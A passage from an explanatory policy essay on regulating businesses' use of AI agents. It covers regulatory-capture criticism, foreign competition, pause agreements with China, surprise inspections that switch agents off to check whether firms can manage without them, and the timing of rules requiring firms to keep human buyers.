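Some critics think the plans mainly serve the companies that propose them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects the firms it is supposed to restrain. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic faced this accusation. The criticism matters to users because licences and audits cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. If these costs drove small developers out of the market, the manufacturer would have fewer alternatives when its supplier raised fees.

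The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would most restrain the companies with the strongest models. Legislators could reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the largest models, as Amodei suggested in June, and by requiring suppliers to help customers switch to competitors.

### Foreign rivals, cheating and late rules

A national rule does not bind foreign competitors. If the manufacturer had to use human buyers, a factory abroad could keep its agents and undercut it. Governments can sometimes tax imports to make up the difference, as the European Union has begun to do for the carbon emitted in making steel and cement. But customs officers would find it very hard to tell whether a foreign factory had used agents to order its screws. Bans are therefore most practical for work that has to happen in one place, such as unloading ships. For other work, a fallback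 rule is easier to sustain than a ban because it gives foreign rivals a smaller advantage.

Developers face the same problem with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause first to show that it was serious. Amodei fears that if the United States paused, authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. DigiconAsia reports that Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark think a meaningful pause would need laboratories in several countries to follow common rules.

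An agreement to stop using software is easier to cheat on than an agreement to stop using cranes. A studio cannot tell whether a writer asked a chatbot for a scene, and a buyer who is required to choose a vendor personally could copy an agent's choice. An inspector could more easily check that a firm can manage without AI than that it never uses AI. The inspector could have the agents switched off for a week, without warning, and see whether the firm still filled its orders at reasonable prices. A firm might hire temporary staff to pass an inspection it expected, but it could not do so overnight.

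The timing of a rule may matter more than its wording. One firm that goes back to human buyers can hire from the few who remain, but there are too few for a whole industry to do the same at once. If ten manufacturers each need ten buyers and only thirty are left in the trade, a law that makes all ten firms switch back together will leave seventy jobs empty and drive up the thirty buyers' pay.

A government that acts late would have to phase in the return to human staff over the years it takes to train them, while firms kept using agents they distrusted. During those years, firms and workers whose income had come to depend on AI could campaign against the rule. If the government acted while most firms still employed experienced buyers, it could instead require each firm to keep a few. But it would have to persuade firms to pay for a fallback before they saw much reason to want one.
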